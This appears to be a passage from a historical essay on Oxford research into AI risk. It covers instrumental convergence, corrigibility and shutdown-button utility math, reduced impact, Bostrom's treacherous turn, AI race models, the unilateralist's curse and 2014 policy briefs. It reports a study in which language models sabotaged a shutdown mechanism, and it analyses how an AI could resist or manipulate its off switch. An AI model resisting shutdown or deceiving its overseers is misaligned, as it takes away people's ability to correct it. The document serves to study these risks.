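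Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could consider the idea but would have no reason to adopt it. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips asks whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard of "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal is nearly always worse. The exceptions involve threats and bargains. If a more powerful AI offered it 10^17 paperclips for changing its goal, and threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refused, the machine would change its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore separates a strong thesis, that goals and intelligence can be combined freely in any environment, from a weak one, that each combination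 is possible in some environment. Threats like this count against only the strong thesis.

Häggström's reply answers the charge of using a word in two senses, because planning that takes in the whole world is still planning for a goal. Müller and Cannon point out that humans revise their goals after reflection, but that shows only that some minds work this way. Häggström left open the possibility that there are objective moral truths and that grasping them changes what any intelligent agent pursues, in which case the paperclip machine might adopt better goals. The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable AI of the soldier's kind could do enormous damage.

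A separate weakness of instrumental convergence is that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values his time more. He modelled an agent with randomly chosen desires and found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires, and keep more options open later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by hoarding resources first.

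Even the claim that an AI would try to preserve its goals is disputed. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent that drops a goal is not irrational, because it no longer has the goal it is failing to serve. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to consider gaining power worth the disempowerment of humanity.

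In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of Bostrom's claim. If one option leaves open every future that another does, and more, then for an ideal planner no final goal can make the wider option worse, and many goals make it better. But if each option leaves open a future that the other rules out, nobody can tell which is more attractive without knowing the goal, so convergence predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Bostrom's thesis is therefore most reliable for a superintelligence without rivals and predicts much less about earlier systems.

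Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish later tested some of this on real models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave leading models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the models finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in one setup 97% of the time, and some did so despite an explicit instruction not to. This fits the idea that an AI might try to survive in order to finish a task, but the rate of sabotage changed a lot with the wording of the instructions, so the models may partly have misjudged which instruction took priority. Sabotaging one shutdown to finish a simple task is also much less extreme than pursuing a goal without limit.

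### Making an AI indifferent to its off switch

If an AI has a reason to stop people from switching it off, its designers could try to remove that reason. In *Utility indifference*, written the year before the programme began, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A superintelligent AI would take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, so that it gave the same number whether or not the explosion happened. The designers would not need to understand the AI's other goals to do this.

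He later developed the idea with three researchers from MIRI. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They studied an AI with a shutdown button and set five requirements. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any machine or program it builds should obey the button too. If no one presses the button, the AI should pursue its normal goal.

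Suppose that working on is worth 100 to the AI, that shutting down is worth 0, and that there is a 50% chance of someone pressing the button. For a cost of 1, the AI can either jam the button or trick someone into pressing it. If it does neither, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Jamming the button gives it 99, so it jams the button. A big fixed reward for shutting down has the opposite fault, because the AI then gains by doing something alarming enough to make its makers press the button. The solution is to add a correction to the shutdown utility:

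correction = expected utility if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown utility if someone does

Here the correction is 100 − 0 = 100. The table compares the three schemes.

| Utility if someone presses the button | Leave the button alone | Jam it | Trick someone into pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 99 | −1 |
| Fixed reward of 150 | 125 | 99 | 149 |
| 0 plus the correction | 100 | 99 | 99 |

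With the correction, the AI's best choice is to leave the button alone. The correction also adjusts to circumstances. If the AI wins a lottery and continuing to work becomes worth 1,000, the correction rises to 1,000. Once the button is pressed, the AI gets the same correction whatever it does next, so shutting down is still its best choice.

Soares and colleagues nevertheless judged the method insufficient. An AI might, for example, be writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, where making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower its utility by 1. Without that code, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which scores −1,000 under the shutdown utility. If the AI leaves the code out, it gets 100 when nobody presses the button. When someone does, it gets −1,000 plus a correction of 1,100, which is again 100. If it writes the code, it gets 99 either way, so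 it leaves the code out. Because the correction fully offsets any damage to its own shutdown, the AI also won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to keep the button working or to build it into a successor.

The AI also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5. But if the AI builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the AI values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might solve this problem. They thought the neglect of successors was harder to fix because it comes from the balancing itself. They noted that Armstrong's own version avoids that neglect, but that an AI using it would act as if it had false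 beliefs and take bad gambles.

They also rejected the simpler plan of penalising deception and resistance, because an AI with a reason to resist would search for forms of resistance that the penalty's definition had missed. They thought the best designs would never give the AI that reason. They did not find a solution, and they doubted that any simple mixture of a normal goal and a shutdown goal would work.

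Armstrong's other approach, reduced impact, was to limit how much an AI changes the world, whatever its goal. He developed it with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). The AI loses utility in proportion to how much the world differs from how it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. Under this rule, an AI built to make paperclips might make a few and leave everything else alone. The main difficulty is deciding which differences count. Any action eventually changes the weather and the positions of molecules, so a very fine measure would stop the AI from doing anything. A coarser measure might miss a change that matters enormously to people. The designers also want some effects, such as a cure for a disease, and have to exempt these without exempting harmful ones.

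### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had planned a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own because, as Sandberg recalls, the problem of self-improving machines proved much deeper than Bostrom had expected. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and its members wrote papers at the same time. In 2013 Armstrong cited the forthcoming book as *Superintelligence: Groundwork to a Strategic Analysis of the Machine Intelligence Revolution*. It was published in 2014 with the subtitle *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

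The two theses of 2012 went into the book almost unchanged. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), the start of a series of blog posts on it, found little difference between the old and new arguments for orthogonality. Bostrom also used the survey of AI experts, the group's work on oracles and Armstrong's model of a race to build AI. His central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines may reach human-level intelligence and then improve themselves, or design better machines, until they far surpass people.
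2. The first superintelligence could gain such a lead that nobody could stop it.
3. Its final goal need not resemble human values, and almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and remove threats.
4. Unless its makers have found a way to give it the right goal, the default outcome may be an existential catastrophe.

Watching the machine's behaviour might not help. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while weak, because that serves its goal, and stops once it is strong enough to resist correction. As Gallow notes, Bostrom wrote only that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing this outcome, and he never set the argument out formally.

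*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Sandberg, who was Bostrom's colleague, credits it with helping to start a worldwide debate. Others also took up the book quickly. The *Corrigibility* paper was using its vocabulary within months, and new grants for research on AI risk followed. Sceptics such as Oren Etzioni thought superintelligence was too distant to worry about.

Eric Drexler, also at FHI, made a deeper criticism in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), questioning whether anyone needed to build an agent with goals of its own. He argued that a collection of AI services could provide many of the same benefits with less of the risk, and would be closer to what engineers and companies build and value. If he is right, the third step of Bostrom's argument may not apply to any system. Tarsney gives a reason to doubt that people will stop at such services. A system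 that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour, so people will choose to make AI more agent-like. A language model is not much of an agent on its own, but developers now routinely put it inside a program that turns its plans into actions. Drexler's alternative is still possible, but companies have strong commercial reasons not to stick to it.

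## Why separate actors take too much risk, and what governments were told

Bostrom and his colleagues also worried about catastrophes that nobody wants. A team might skimp on safety because a rival was close behind, or one well-meaning scientist might publish something dangerous that all the others had decided to keep secret. In 2013 they wrote simple models of both situations, and in 2014 members of the group raised their concerns about new technologies with governments.

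### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that anyone who wants to help humanity as a whole should usually put preventing existential catastrophes first. His reason was the size of the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10^16 more human lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is then worth

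10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

or a hundred million. This is an expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. Bostrom considered the estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds running on computers. Including both, he put the potential at 10^52 lives or more.

The calculation assumes that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and that creating a good life is as valuable as preserving one. Someone who thinks we have no reason to create happy people will reject the calculation. Bostrom pointed out that other moral views also oppose extinction, for example because they hold that we have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, but those views don't produce such enormous numbers.

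From this he drew a rule of thumb, which he called "maxipok", to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He did not think it held in every case, since people have other moral aims. He also distinguished it from the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so anyone following that rule would act as if extinction were coming and just enjoy the time left.

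Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepted Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument and criticised the calculation. For all 10^16 lives to be lived, humanity has to survive this century and the ten million after it. To have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, it must face an existential risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk estimate it at 15% to 20% for this century, roughly 100,000 times higher. People alive today can also do little about the dangers of distant centuries.

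If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, surviving this one would secure only about five centuries of human life on average, including this one. With a billion people in each century, cutting this century's risk by 10^−8 would save about 50 lives instead of a hundred million. Thorstad had already argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

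Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who was affiliated with the programme, replied in a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He wrote that Bostrom's argument requires only a small chance, such as one in a million, that risk will eventually fall to a very low level. The people who reduce risk today don't have to cause that later fall. Such low levels are possible, since the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years.

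Ord's reply makes the long future relevant again, but it doesn't restore Bostrom's figure. A one-in-a-million chance of getting the 10^16 lives adds at most 100 lives to the 50 above. Reaching anything near a hundred million requires assuming that lasting safety is fairly likely or using one of the much larger estimates of how many lives the future could hold. Ord suggested that a better criticism would be to distrust expected values that come mostly from unlikely, extremely good outcomes. Bostrom had acknowledged in a note that very small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

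Bostrom's other main claim, which doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, is that safety from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to provide it. Even a large country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit, so countries and companies will tend to provide too little. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born and can't pay for it. Bostrom also warned that talk of speculative dangers could serve as an excuse for aggression or for curbing civil liberties.

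### A race to build the first AI

Competition makes this worse, because a careful developer may lose to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. FHI issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

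Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a safe AI of its own with a probability of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*

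The follower never wins, but its presence makes the leader's AI more dangerous, because the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*, its advantage divided by the level of enmity. The paper gives the same limit. If Δ/*e* is above 1, the leader can be completely safe. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, which gives a 60% chance of disaster, and 0.2 when enmity is 1, which gives an 80% chance.

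This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Both teams might still gain by changing together. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader expects 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If the follower agreed to let the leader take full precautions, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5. But once the leader had slowed down, the follower could break the agreement, win with a safety level just under 0.8, and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the agreement would need to be enforced. At an enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing from the agreement.

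Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1.

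When µ = 1, the largest possible gap in capability equals the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. The paper's formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
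| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and is always lowest when teams don't know how their capabilities compare. Two teams that know they are exactly level will each cut safety to get ahead of the other, until neither takes any precautions. If they don't know where they stand, each has to allow for the possibility that it is already far ahead, in which case cutting safety would add danger for no benefit.

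The claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises with every increase in knowledge is too strong. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when teams know everything than when they know only their own capability. The order changes when capability matters more. At µ = 2, two teams at full enmity face a risk of 0% with no knowledge, 33% when they know only their own capability and 42% when they know everything.

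Extra teams can even reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weaker still. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the ignorant case, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. They recommended building trust, merging projects and favouring research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Secrecy about capabilities could help in some races, but they noted that it also makes trust and agreements harder.

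They listed several simplifications: real teams have rough information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions over time. Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, suggested adding a government regulator. They also questioned whether safety always slows a team down, since a system may have to be safe in some respects to work at all.

Both changes matter a lot in the two-team race. If precautions slow a team only half as much, the leader's limit doubles from Δ/*e* to 2Δ/*e*. With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If precautions don't slow a team at all, neither team has a reason to skimp. A regulator who enforced a minimum safety of 0.5 would raise the leader's level to 0.7, even at full enmity, because the follower could no longer cut safety enough to overtake it. Because the results depend so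 much on quantities nobody has measured, the model is a poor guide to how dangerous any actual race is. It is more useful for finding which changes would make a race safer.

### The unilateralist's curse

Part of the problem would remain even without the rivalry. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the common good but judge independently whether an action would serve it. The School's page for an earlier version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), lists the positions Bostrom and Sandberg held in the programme.

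Suppose that an action is harmful and that each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the chance that somebody does is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five people each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten people it is 89%. The decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion, so this can happen even if nobody is reckless or biased. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

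One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt them. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The same problem can block good actions when any member of a group has a veto.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity": people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They described several ways to do this, including sharing evidence and reasoning, although that doesn't help when the dangerous act is sharing the information. People can also ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it bad, and act only if it still looks good. In one of the paper's examples, a person's estimates of an action's value are typically off by 1 unit. The only person able to act should go ahead if their estimate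 is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 when two people can act and to 1 when four can.

People can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. If the five people above took a majority vote, the chance of going ahead with the harmful action would fall from 67% to 6%. Letting any one of them decide for the group, such as the tallest, would reduce it to 20%. These figures assume that their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty report, they would tend to be wrong together, and a vote would help much less.

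An obvious objection to the principle is that it would have silenced people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it was "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made history go better. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them.

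They answered that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won the vote if it had included people outside the government. They added that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful correction. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so deference may be weaker and the curse more harmful.

The suggestion about Ellsberg is the weakest of these answers, because a person who wants to act can usually imagine a group of voters who would agree. The point about deference is sound, but it makes the principle good advice only in fields where people are already too ready to act alone. Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery must first judge whether their field is like that, and the paper gives no way to measure it.

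### The policy texts of 2014

According to Sandberg, the School wanted its researchers to show how their work could change the world and was willing to support their approaches to policymakers. In September 2014 seven researchers, including Bostrom and Ord, signed a policy brief, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). It covers synthetic biology, deliberate changes to the climate, home manufacturing of dangerous goods, and artificial general intelligence. Ord signed it as a member of the programme.

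The brief repeats the argument about public goods and adds a political one. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies and regulators, who will lobby against it, while the benefits are spread over everyone and are hard to see. The brief also estimates the expected economic loss from a global catastrophe, leaving out the far future. It values all future economic activity at $2,000 trillion and assumes a 10% risk over the century of a catastrophe that would destroy a tenth of that value, which gives an expected loss of $200 billion a year. The 10% comes from a poll of participants at a 2008 conference on global risks in Oxford, so the estimate is no more reliable than their guesses.

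The seven researchers asked governments to pay scientists to report on the dangers of their own fields and to commission a review like the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. They also proposed a contact point for anonymous safety warnings, compulsory insurance for dangerous research, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The only proposal specifically about AI was to subsidize safe virtual environments for developing and testing it.

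*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) appeared in a volume of evidence accompanying the annual report of the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser. Beckstead and Ord argued that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe out humanity soon. People have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if the risk had been 1 in 500 per century, they would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting that long. There is no such record of people surviving newly invented technologies.

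Beckstead and Ord quoted the Müller and Bostrom survey on AI but warned that its response rate was low and that building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. They also described a 2009 meeting of about 20 leading AI researchers, who were mostly sceptical of radical outcomes, and criticised the meeting's report for not explaining that scepticism. They concluded that nobody could rule out a serious risk from AI, and asked the government to consider it when looking for future dangers, assessing risks and funding policy research. The volume states that its contents are not government policy.

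Neither the brief nor the chapter had much traceable effect. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a statement written for a 2021 national assessment to show the influence of the university's research, mentions neither, although the university had good reason to include them if it could show that they had changed a policy. The statement credits *Superintelligence* with changing the public debate, and says that Owen Cotton-Barratt's testimony in March 2016 informed a House of Commons committee's call for a standing commission on AI. Cotton-Barratt was one of the brief's seven signatories, so some of its ideas may have reached Parliament through his testimony.

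The Government Office for Science, which had published the 2014 volume, later wrote a report on the future risks of the most advanced AI, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. This does not show that Beckstead and Ord had brought the subject to the office. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord later proposed to Parliament that government departments have special units for extreme risks, including one to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.
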